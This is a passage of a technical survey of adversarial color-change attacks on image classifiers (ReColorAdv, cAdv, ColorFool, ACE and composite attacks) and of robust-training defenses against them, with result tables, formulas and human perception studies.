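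| Recolor + pixel | 88.5 | 19.5 | 36.3 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Spatial + pixel | 82.1 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| No attack, grayscale | 88.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolor, grayscale | 85.8 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

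The TRADES row offers a practical counterpart to the theorem. That network classifies 84.4% of images correctly when they are unaltered, 59.2% under recoloring and 53.6% under the pixel-norm attack. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same image, 28.4% of images would survive both (59.2 + 53.6 − 84.4). The combined attack leaves only 22.0%, so at least 6.4% of images withstand each attack alone but not the two together. (This bound is calculated from the table and does not appear in the paper.)

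Recoloring alone is a weaker attack than the pixel-norm attack, as two NeurIPS reviewers of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper pointed out. One added that recoloring contributes little once an attacker combines spatial and pixel changes. The table largely supports this. Adding recoloring to that combination lowers the TRADES network's accuracy from 8.6% to 5.7% and the pixel-trained network's from 2.7% to 2.2%.

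Much of ReColorAdv's effect doesn't require the full three-dimensional map. Three ordinary tone curves, one per channel, are enough to defeat an undefended network on most images if the attacker can use gradients to choose them. In a separate test on an undefended network, Laidlaw and Feizi gave each channel its own curve, so that the new red value, for instance, depended only on the old red value. In RGB, accuracy fell to 9.3% with these curves and 8.2% with the full map. In CIELUV, it fell to 8.4% with the curves and 4.4% with the full map.

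The robust accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high. The recolor-trained network scored 50.2% against recoloring when the test search ran for 100 steps, but 45.8% when it ran for 300. A longer search might reduce the score further.

For some networks trained on combinations, the extra steps made a much larger difference. The network trained on recoloring and pixel changes together scored 21.4% against the pixel-norm attack after 100 steps and 7.5% after 300, while the network trained on pixel changes alone fell only from 32.2% to 30.6%. The combined training seems to have slowed gradient search without making the network robust. This may be why training on more attacks often gave worse results in the table than training on one.

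### Why grayscale conversion doesn't stop a recoloring attack

Converting images to grayscale barely helps against ReColorAdv, although a classifier that used only the value channel would be immune to Hosseini and Poovendran's shifts. Conversion lowers the undefended network's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raises its accuracy under recoloring from 3.0% to only 4.1%. With training on ReColorAdv, the grayscale network does worse than the color one, at 38.9% against 45.8%.

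ReColorAdv can also change lightness, by amounts that can differ from color to color. Suppose a green hill and a blue sky have the same lightness, so the boundary between them disappears in grayscale. If the attacker lightens the greens by 6 units and darkens the blues by 6, a boundary of 12 units appears in the gray image. The smoothness penalty allows this if the two colors are far enough apart. The attacker therefore still uses the original colors to decide which regions to brighten, even though the network can no longer use them to recognize anything.

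ReColorAdv is therefore not purely a test of color invariance. A network can ignore hue completely and still fail.

### Was pixel-norm training really the better defense?

The pixel-trained network beat the recolor-trained one by only about 5 points under the CIELUV attack, but by 74.9% to 43.5% under the RGB version. TRADES did better still, but some of its lead may come from size, because Laidlaw and Feizi describe a TRADES network elsewhere in the paper as a WideResNet, a larger design.

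A weak training recipe could explain the gap. The pixel-trained ResNet-32 kept only 30.6% accuracy against the attack it was trained on, which is low for CIFAR-10. Leaving half of each batch unaltered could also explain the gap, but only if it hurt recolor training more than pixel-norm training, which used the same mix.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison with a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through the data, and used 200 attack steps in the recoloring test. They also ran it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The pixel-norm limit in testing was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100.

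| Trained on | CIFAR-10: clean | Recolor | Pixel | ImageNet-100: clean | Recolor | Pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | 86.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 81.7% | 37.5% | 55.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 60.6% | 52.5% | – | – | – |
| Recolor | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% |
| Recolor, double the limit | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | – | – | – |
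| Perceptual attack | 82.4% | 71.0% | 30.2% | 72.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% |

With this recipe, recolor training instead beats pixel-norm training against recoloring, by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 31.8 points on ImageNet-100. It lowers clean accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-100 the recolor-trained network is slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. Weak training probably explains the earlier result, although too much changed between the two experiments to be sure which difference mattered.

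Doubling the color limit in training raised accuracy at the original limit from 65.0% to 81.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of changes helps robustness carry over to new images, even when the attack at test time is the same. Training limits for a color family should therefore probably be wider than the changes expected in use.

The better recipe did not make protection carry over more evenly between the two kinds of attack. Recolor training still protects very little against pixel changes (8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet-100), while pixel-norm training protects considerably against recoloring. Much of this follows from the definitions. Any recoloring that moves every stored value by at most 8/255 is also an allowed pixel change, so pixel-norm training already covers it, and ReColorAdv's limits are only a few times larger. But pixel noise shifts pixels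 of the same color by different amounts, which no recoloring can do.

A test in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) bears on this explanation. It counts an image as correct only if the network withstands both the pixel-norm attack it was trained on and ReColorAdv at its original limits. For the CIFAR-10 networks with pixel-norm training, adding ReColorAdv lowered accuracy by between 0 and 0.13 points, so recoloring fooled them on almost none of the images that had withstood the pixel attack.

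On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the result depended on the type of pixel-norm limit. With a limit of 8/255 on each value, adding ReColorAdv again did not lower accuracy. With a limit of 0.5 on the total change (the square root of the summed squares over the whole image), it lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 72.2%. An ImageNette image has many more pixels than a CIFAR-10 image, so the same total, spread evenly, allows a smaller change in each pixel, and more recolorings fall outside the changes the network was trained on.

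Pixel-norm training protects against recolorings that are not much larger than the pixel changes it covers. This would explain why it failed against Hosseini and Poovendran's large hue shifts.

### Robustness to recoloring without training on it

The last row of the ResNet-50 table comes from perceptual adversarial training, which limits how much an alteration may change a neural network's internal activations instead of how much it may change the image's pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues take activations from several layers for the original and altered images, rescale them, and measure the distance between them. They chose this distance because it tracks human judgments of similarity well.

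This training never uses ReColorAdv, yet the network scored 71.0% against it on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.0% for recolor training at the original limit. But recolor training at double the limit scored higher than both and lost much less clean accuracy than this training did. On ImageNet-100, recolor training scored 69.3%, compared with 45.1% for this training.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* improved perceptual training with an extra penalty. For each image, a search looks for the two allowed versions that make the network's outputs differ most, and training then reduces that difference:

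$$\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2 .$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of allowed versions of the image $x$, $h$ gives the network's outputs and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Ordinary adversarial training only teaches the network to label the worst version correctly, whereas the penalty pushes it to give nearly the same outputs throughout the set. In one CIFAR-10 setting, the penalty raised accuracy against ReColorAdv from 60.8% to 80.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. That nearly matches recolor training at double the limit. However, accuracy against the pixel-norm attack fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

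*MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard that scores defenses against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, uses ReColorAdv as its color attack. It estimates the best possible accuracy against an attack by training a ResNet-18 on that attack directly. For small recolorings this estimate may be too low, since training with a wider limit on color changes, or on a different attack, has sometimes given higher accuracy.

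### Are the recolorings hard to see?

Laidlaw and Feizi allow larger changes than a pixel-norm attack does because they expect people to notice a uniform change less than a scattered one. Laidlaw and colleagues later tested how visible the changes are. They showed online participants an original ImageNet-100 image and an attacked version, for one second each with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called identical pairs different 4.1% of the time.

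| Attack | Limit | Pairs called different | Success against a network trained on the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 | 14% | 14.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.12 | 75% | 71.1% |
| Pixel-norm | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| Pixel-norm | 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |

At its original limit of 0.06, ReColorAdv was about as noticeable as a pixel-norm attack at 8/255 and succeeded much less often. By this measure, an attacker who wants to stay hidden does better with pixel noise. Recoloring may still help as part of an attack. Laidlaw and Feizi estimated visibility with a neural network instead of human viewers, and found that combining recoloring with pixel changes altered the image least for a given success rate.

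The viewing test is also strict about color changes. When two versions of a photograph appear one after the other, even a slight tint shows up as a sudden change across the whole picture. Someone who sees only the recolored photograph could easily mistake a much stronger tint for an ordinary photo filter, and attacks that imitate such filters allow much larger color changes.

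## What do colorization networks and photo filters add?

Several attacks allow much larger color changes than ReColorAdv. They keep the picture plausible in other ways, such as by recoloring it with a network trained on real photographs or by using only the adjustments found in a photo editor.

### Recoloring one region at a time

A colorization network adds color to black-and-white photographs. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, turned one into an attack called cAdv. The network takes a picture's CIELAB lightness and a few color hints (the true $a$ and $b$ values at scattered points) and fills in the color everywhere else. cAdv uses gradients to adjust the hints and their locations until the classifier mislabels the recolored picture.

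To keep the result realistic, cAdv sorts the pixels into eight groups by color and measures how certain the colorization network is about each group. It takes hints from the groups where the network is most certain, so those regions keep roughly their original colors. Regions that could plausibly be many colors, such as a painted wall, can change.

cAdv passes the lightness through unaltered, so it could do almost nothing to a classifier that used only lightness. ReColorAdv, which can change lightness too, defeated such a classifier easily.

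A more aggressive version of cAdv changes the colorization network's weights. When the target label was "golf cart", this version tinted the whole picture green, which Bhattad and colleagues attribute to the grass in most photographs of golf carts.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) limits color changes where people would notice them. A segmentation network, which labels each region of a picture, first finds people, sky, vegetation and water. ColorFool restricts the color shifts in those regions and lets everything else, such as a car, take almost any color. It then tries random shifts until one fools the classifier. Its weaknesses are that segmentation errors leave visible seams and that unprotected objects can end up in colors they never have in real life.

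*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces this free choice with colors from real pictures. The attack uses a library of color distributions built from a large set of labeled scene photographs, and recolors each region of an image to match a distribution from the library. It then fine-tunes the result with gradients from a substitute model, so the attacker doesn't need the target classifier's weights.

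None of these attacks fits the functional threat model, because they can give two pixels of the same gray different colors if one belongs to a wall and the other to a road. Real light can also do this, for instance when a lamp reaches only half of a room. But where the lamp's light ends depends on the geometry of the scene, while ColorFool and Natural Color Fool change color at the edges of objects.

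### A photo editor's curve for each channel

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, restricted the attacker to a tool that most photo editors offer, a curve that maps the old values of a channel to new ones. Their attack, ACE, divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal pieces and makes the curve a straight line within each. The formula below comes from a longer version of the work, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, which renamed the attack AdvCF. For a value $x$ in the $k$-th piece,

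$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}.$$

The attacker chooses the positive numbers $\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_K$, and $\theta_{\text{sum}}$ is their total. The curve rises by $\theta_i/\theta_{\text{sum}}$ over piece $i$. These ratios are positive and add up to 1, so the curve always starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls.

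Take four pieces with $\theta=(0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25)$, which add up to 1.5. The curve rises by 1/6, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, so it passes through 0.167 at $x=0.25$, 0.667 at $x=0.5$ and 0.833 at $x=0.75$. Now apply it to the green channel only. The orange pixel with stored values 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 has its green value in the second piece, and the new value is

$$\tfrac16+(4\times0.40-1)\times\tfrac12\approx0.467.$$

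Its hue moves from 20 to about 27 degrees. A mid-gray pixel changes more visibly, because its green value rises from 0.50 to 0.667 while red and blue stay at 0.50. Contrast in the green channel doubles for values between 0.25 and 0.5 and shrinks by a third everywhere else.

The search starts with every $\theta_i$ equal to $1/K$, which leaves the image unchanged. It then follows the gradient of the correct label's lead over the best wrong one, and clips every $\theta_i$ to the range from $1/K$ to $\epsilon/K$ after each step. The original version of ACE penalized large changes instead of setting these hard limits. With 64 pieces for each of three channels, the attacker has 192 settings, compared with 46,875 for ReColorAdv in RGB.

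ACE comes closer to a change of light than hue rotation does, because it can tint a gray. Its curve for the blue channel can raise 0.50 to 0.69, as doubling the blue light did. But the curve's endpoints are fixed, so ACE always leaves white as white and can't reproduce some common changes of light. If a lamp gives only half as much blue light, a white wall's stored blue value falls from 1 to about 0.73 and the wall looks yellow. ACE can't turn a white wall yellow or dim it.

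ALA, an adversarial lightness attack, applies the same general kind of curve to CIELAB lightness and leaves the two color axes unchanged. cAdv does the opposite, changing color but not lightness. Because ALA changes lightness, converting images to grayscale would not stop it.

Zhao and colleagues compared four of the color attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They first tuned the attacks to fool unseen networks about equally often. Against Inception-V3, the network whose gradients were available, cAdv succeeded on 93.0% of images, ReColorAdv on 90.0%, ACE on 88.7% and ColorFool on 60.2%. ColorFool had 500 random trials per image and took 40 seconds, while ACE used 100 gradient steps and took 12 seconds.

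Much of ACE's success comes from using the gradient to choose the color curves. When Zhao and colleagues drew the curves at random within the same limits, the attack was far weaker, even with ten times as many trials. Dividing the curves into more pieces strengthened the gradient search but weakened the random one, since random draws are unlikely to get many settings right at once.

### How much harm does an ordinary filter do?

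Instagram filters also make large, smooth color changes, but they aren't designed to fool classifiers. Zhao and colleagues applied two popular filters, Nashville and Toaster, and then ran a version of ACE that steers the image toward each filter's look while searching for a color change that makes the classifier mislabel it.

| Images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 95.1% |
| Nashville filter | 86.2% |
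| Toaster filter | 87.8% |
| ACE steered toward Nashville | 8.7% |
| ACE steered toward Toaster | 8.5% |

The plain filters lower accuracy by 8.9 and 7.3 points, while the searched versions lower it by more than 86, so most of the damage comes from the search. But steered ACE is penalized only slightly for departing from the filtered look, so some of the extra damage may come from color changes that the Instagram filters don't make.

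Plain photo filters raised the classifier's error rate from 4.9% to 13.8% with Nashville and 12.2% with Toaster, so an everyday edit made it wrong about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often. Zhao and colleagues describe these filters as having little impact, which seems to understate the harm. Robust training would need to reduce this kind of loss to be useful outside security.

One network, which rates the aesthetic quality of photographs, held up much better against steered ACE. When the attacker tried to make it rate good pictures as bad, steered ACE succeeded on 25.6% of images with the Nashville look and 39.3% with Toaster, while pixel-norm attacks succeeded on all of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network had learned features that survive fairly uniform color changes. If so, ordinary training can produce some color robustness when the task calls for it.

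### Training on adversarial filters

Zhao and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 network on ACE images, using 64 pieces and $\epsilon=8$. They compared it with an undefended network and one trained on pixel-norm attacks at 8/255.

| Trained on | Clean images | ACE | ColorFool | ReColorAdv | Pixel-norm attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 95.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 7.8% |
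| Pixel-norm attack | 86.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% | 20.1% | 49.6% |
| ACE | 87.2% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

ACE training raises accuracy against ACE attacks from 7.1% to 54.0%. It lowers clean accuracy by 8.4 points, about as much as pixel-norm training does and much more than the 1.4 points that Laidlaw and colleagues lost with recolor training on CIFAR-10.

Training against either ACE or the pixel-norm attack gives almost no robustness to the other. The ACE-trained network is slightly less accurate than the undefended one against pixel changes, and pixel-norm training adds only about 9 points against ACE. The pixel-norm attack in this experiment was probably not very strong, since it left the undefended network with 7.8% accuracy, while attacks in other tests have reduced such networks to zero. A stronger attack would lower the figures in that column.

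The ACE-trained network's robustness also depends on the attack's limits. Its accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues tested it with a larger $\epsilon$, and also when they kept $\epsilon$ fixed but gave the curve more pieces. The second drop is expected, because any curve with 32 pieces is also a possible curve with 64, so the attacker keeps every earlier option and gains finer control.

ACE training raised accuracy against ColorFool from 7.4% to 42.4% in the table, which is surprising because ColorFool recolors each region separately, and no set of three curves can do that. Robustness to one large recoloring can evidently carry over to another. ColorFool's random search is weak, and a gradient search over the same region colors might fool the ACE-trained network more often. But the same random search reduced the pixel-trained network's accuracy to 0.7%, so ACE training clearly made a difference.

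### Does the size of the change explain what carries over?

Pixel-norm training gave Laidlaw and Feizi's network substantial protection against ReColorAdv, but it failed against ACE. The obvious possible explanation is that ACE makes larger changes, because ReColorAdv's limits are only a few times the pixel-norm limit.

ACE's limits allow the steepest piece of a curve to be $\epsilon$ times as steep as the flattest. To push one value as far as possible, the attacker makes the curve steep over the darkest part of the range and flat over the rest. If the steep part covers a fraction $p$ of the range, then the value $p$ moves to

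$$\frac{p\,\epsilon}{p\,\epsilon+1-p}.$$

The move is largest at $p=1/(\sqrt{\epsilon}+1)$, where it equals $(\sqrt{\epsilon}-1)/(\sqrt{\epsilon}+1)$. For $\epsilon=8$ that is about 0.48, and a dark value of 0.26 becomes a bright 0.74. This is 15 times the pixel-norm limit of 8/255 and almost five times ReColorAdv's RGB limit of 0.1. For every ACE curve to stay within 8/255, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most about 1.13. (These figures follow from the formula and do not appear in the paper.)

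The pixel-trained network's results fit this explanation. It keeps 49.6% accuracy against the pixel changes it trained on, 20.1% against ReColorAdv, 16.5% against ACE and 0.7% against ColorFool, which puts almost no limit on color changes in unprotected regions. The ReColorAdv figure is well below the roughly 50% in Laidlaw and Feizi's test, and larger color changes may explain this gap too. Zhao and colleagues ran ReColorAdv at a limit of 0.18, three times the original, in their ImageNet comparison, and a similar limit on CIFAR-10 would account for the drop.

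The ACE-trained network doesn't fit this pattern. It learned to withstand shifts of up to 0.48 but failed against pixel changes a fifteenth as large. The form of the change matters more than its size here. Curve training, like recolor training, gives pixels of the same color the same new color, so the network never trains on the differences that pixel noise creates between them.

The form of the color change probably also explains the 8.5% against ReColorAdv. Zhao and colleagues point out that ReColorAdv's changes are more localized than ACE's. In ReColorAdv, a pixel's new red value can depend on its green and blue values, whereas in ACE it depends only on the old red value. Laidlaw and Feizi found that in RGB, a separate curve for each channel did nearly as much damage as a map that combines the channels, but they tested a network with no defense. An attacker facing a network trained on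 curves would naturally use changes that curves can't make.

Which attack makes larger changes is also less clear than the limits suggest, because it depends on the measure. In the original ACE experiments, Zhao and colleagues measured the changes that each attack made to ImageNet-style images. ReColorAdv moved the most affected value in an image by 64/255 on average, and ACE moved it by 46/255. The typical change (the root mean square over all values, calculated here from the paper's totals) was about 9/255 for ReColorAdv and 20/255 for ACE. These figures differ because ReColorAdv made a few large changes, while ACE made many moderate ones.

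Pixel-norm training therefore seems to be limited by the size of a color change, and curve training by whether a curve can express it. One CIFAR-10 experiment is weak evidence for a general rule. If the rule holds, ACE training is more likely than pixel-norm training to help with ordinary photo filters and camera color errors, which are large and smooth. Zhao and colleagues propose testing this in future work.

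### Do people accept the recolored pictures?

All of these attacks rest on the claim that a large color change can go unnoticed or at least not look suspicious. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim in a larger and more careful study than the attacks' inventors had run. It used cAdv, Natural Color Fool, and Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation attack against a ResNet-50 with pixel-norm training at 4/255, starting from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence.

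Participants, recruited through an online service, had to pass a color-blindness test and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who qualified each rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attack images from a single attack, mixed with six attention checks, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The images appeared one at a time, without the original beside them. In all, 196 people completed the study for the three color attacks.

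| Attack | Participants | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation shift | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues had decided to count an attack as imperceptible if the two averages differed by at most 0.2. The smallest gap among these attacks was about ten times that. Three attacks based on image-generating diffusion models also failed the test, although the best had a gap of only 1.1.

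The oldest and simplest color attack looked the most natural, in large part because it rarely succeeded. It fooled the network on only one image in seven, and people rated only those images, which may well have needed just a mild color shift. Natural Color Fool fooled the network on nearly every image, often with strong color across the whole picture.

That 14.2% success rate is also far below that of the hue and saturation attack on CIFAR-10, which left a pixel-trained network with 8.4% accuracy. Fazlija and colleagues kept only clear, single-object photographs that the network classified with high confidence. This must have made the attack harder, but it may not explain the whole difference.

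The study may make the attacks seem easier to notice than they would be in use, for two reasons. Fooling a robust network takes more distortion, which Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge may have made the colors more garish than in the original papers. The participants also knew to look for edited pictures, unlike someone scrolling past a photograph.

Earlier viewing studies used easier tests. Zhao and colleagues showed 262 online workers an original photograph with two attacked versions below it and asked which version they would rather share on social media. Over 222 photographs, the workers preferred cAdv to ACE 68% of the time and to ColorFool 74% of the time, and they preferred ACE to ColorFool 60% of the time. These preferences don't show whether any of the altered pictures would pass as unaltered, and cAdv, which the workers liked most, did badly in the study by Fazlija and colleagues.

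Subtler color attacks may still go unnoticed. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that shifts an image's color information slightly sideways while leaving brightness unchanged. In the paper's own viewing experiment, people mostly could not tell the altered images from the originals.

Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for human viewers here. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common measures, and the combination ranked Natural Color Fool best of the six attacks, although people found that attack the least convincing. The ColorFool paper had relied on such an automatic score. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the color attacks better, rating between 89% and 95% of the attacked images negatively and 96% of the real ones positively.

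For robust training, whether people would still give a recolored picture the same label matters more than whether they notice the recoloring. Participants in the SCOOTER study rated how modified an image looked but did not name the object in it. A classifier that has to work under colored lamps or on filtered photos should still recognize a lizard with an obvious red cast.

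## Can one model be made robust to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast together?

An attacker can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast all at once. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) built such an attack and trained networks to withstand it. These networks lose far less accuracy than ordinary ones when several properties change together. But they are so much less accurate on unaltered images that an ordinary network does about as well, or better, when the attacker changes only one property.

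### The controls and their limits

Hsiung and colleagues' composite adversarial attack has five controls. Four change the colors of the image and the fifth rotates it by a few degrees. A "full" version adds a pixel-norm attack.

| Control | Effect | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hue | Adds the same angle to every hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplies every HSV saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
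| Brightness | Adds to every stored value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every stored value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the picture | −10° to 10° |
| Pixel-norm attack | Changes each value separately | 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

Hue can rotate all the way around the color wheel, but the other color changes are fairly mild, with much narrower limits than those Zimmerli and colleagues used.

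No combination of the four color controls can tint a gray pixel, so moving all the sliders together still can't imitate a bluer lamp.

To find the worst setting $\delta_k$ of control $k$, the attack uses projected gradient descent, starting from a random value within the limits and repeating

$$\delta_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_k+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial\delta_k)\big).$$

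The step size $\alpha_k$ is constant at 2.5 times the width of the allowed range, divided by twice the number of steps. With the ten steps used in testing, brightness changes by 0.05 per step and hue by 45 degrees, so the hue search could easily skip a narrow band of harmful angles.

The hue formula published by Hsiung and colleagues clips hue to the range from 0 to 360 degrees, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran let hues wrap around the color wheel. With clipping, a blue at 240 degrees shifted by 150 would stop at 360, which is red, instead of wrapping around to an orange at 30. If the code follows the formula, large shifts turn many different colors into the same red.

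The attack adjusts one setting at a time, passing the altered image on to the next adjustment. Adjusting all five settings together worked less well. It fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 30.9% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for the one-at-a-time search. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint search is harder because it has more variables.

### Why the order matters

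The same brightness and contrast settings can produce different images depending on which is applied first. For example, an attacker might add 0.2 of brightness and multiply contrast by 0.7 on two neighboring pixels with stored values of 0.80 and 0.95. If brightness comes first, the values become 1.00 and 1.15, and the second is clipped to 1.00. The contrast step then turns both into 0.70, so the edge between them disappears. If contrast comes first, the values become 0.56 and 0.665, then 0.76 and 0.865, and the edge remains.

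Five controls can be applied in 120 orders, so trying every order for every image would be slow. The attack instead keeps a table $Z$ with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each control. Each entry is the control's weight at that position, and every row and column adds up to 1.

An order is either one sequence or another, so it has no gradient to follow. To get one, the attack builds a blended image by averaging the results of all the controls at each position, using the weights in that row. Suppose brightness has a weight of 0.6 in the first position and contrast has 0.4. The pixel at 0.80 would become 1.00 under brightness and 0.56 under contrast, so its blended value is $0.6\times1.00+0.4\times0.56=0.824$. The blended image changes smoothly with the weights, so the attack can compute which weights raise the loss. It then updates the table:

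$$Z\leftarrow \mathcal{S}\big(\exp(Z+\partial L/\partial Z)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ alternately rescales the rows and columns for 20 rounds, so that each again adds up to about 1. A standard assignment algorithm then picks one order from the table, and the attack runs in that order. This happens at most five times per image. The blended image is used only to help choose the order, not as an attack on the classifier.

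An attack that learns the order in which to apply the five controls leaves an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 44.2% accuracy, compared with 59.7% when the order is random.

### Training on the combined attack

Hsiung and colleagues' defense, generalized adversarial training, runs the full composite attack within the usual training loop. For each batch, the attack applies all five controls and the pixel-norm attack, with seven search steps each. One version applies them in random order, and another learns the order.

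Training a new network this way proved unstable, so they fine-tuned one that already had pixel-norm training. Fine-tuning mostly gave higher clean accuracy than training from scratch, but it still took about three days on 64 graphics processors for ImageNet.

All the networks below are ResNet-50s. The attack learned its order in every test, and the entries are accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Five controls | Five controls + pixel | ImageNet: clean | Five controls | Five controls + pixel |
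| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-norm | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Generalized, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| Generalized, learned order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% | – | – | – |

Compared with ordinary training, generalized training raises accuracy against the five controls by about 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. It lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet.

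Most of that loss probably comes from pixel-norm training rather than from color robustness. The pixel-norm-trained networks are already 8 points below the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and 14 points below it on ImageNet, and generalized training starts from such a network and keeps the pixel-norm attack. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, recolor training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.4 points. Training on the four color controls alone might therefore reduce accuracy much less, but Hsiung and colleagues did not report that experiment.

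Clean accuracy also fell only slightly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A larger network with generalized training scored 93.6% on clean images, against 95.4% for an ordinary one, and 83.7% under the five controls, against 68.7%. Color doesn't indicate which digit a picture shows, so a network probably loses little accuracy by ignoring it.

Under the five controls, the pixel-norm-trained network had less than half the accuracy of the ordinary network, which had no robust training, on both datasets. It is not surprising that pixel-norm training fails to help against changes this large, but it is less obvious why it does harm. The brightness control alone lowers the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 92.1%, but lowers the pixel-norm-trained network's accuracy from 87.0% to 77.0%.

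### One control at a time

The appendix of the paper gives the accuracy of the ImageNet networks when the attacker has just one control.

| Control | Ordinary | Pixel-norm | Generalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Contrast | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |

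In the hue row, the network with generalized training keeps 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 67% for the ordinary network and 61% for the pixel-norm-trained one, so it is clearly the most robust by that measure. But it is effectively tied with the ordinary network in the share of images it classifies correctly, at 51.0% (with a spread of 2.5 points) compared with 50.9%.

The absolute figure matters when choosing a network to use. On saturation, brightness and contrast, the ordinary network is 11 to 14 points ahead even when an attacker picks the worst setting. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network is slightly ahead on hue (81.8% against 81.2%) and 12 to 14 points ahead on the other three.

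Generalized training starts to pay off when the controls combine. Hsiung and colleagues added them one by one on ImageNet:

| Controls | Ordinary | Generalized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |

(The ordinary network's last figure is 20.6% elsewhere in the paper.)

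With hue and saturation alone, the advantage is only 2.4 points. It rises to 11.1 with the addition of rotation, which isn't a color change. The paper's tables have no entry for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast without rotation, so the gain for those four is unknown. It is probably substantial, since adding brightness and contrast in the later rows increases the advantage by another 7 points.

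The controls also do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. If each control independently removed the same share of correct answers as it does alone, the ordinary ImageNet network would keep about 37% accuracy under all five, but it keeps only 20.6%. For the network with generalized training, the same estimate is 43% and the measured accuracy is 38.9%. Both estimates were calculated from the table and do not appear in the paper. So an ordinary network that correctly classifies a slightly dark picture and a slightly tilted one can still fail on a picture that is both, and generalized training removes most of this extra damage. That could matter for ordinary photographs, which often have several faults at once, but these results use the worst settings a search could find.

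### Does robustness to pixel changes get in the way?

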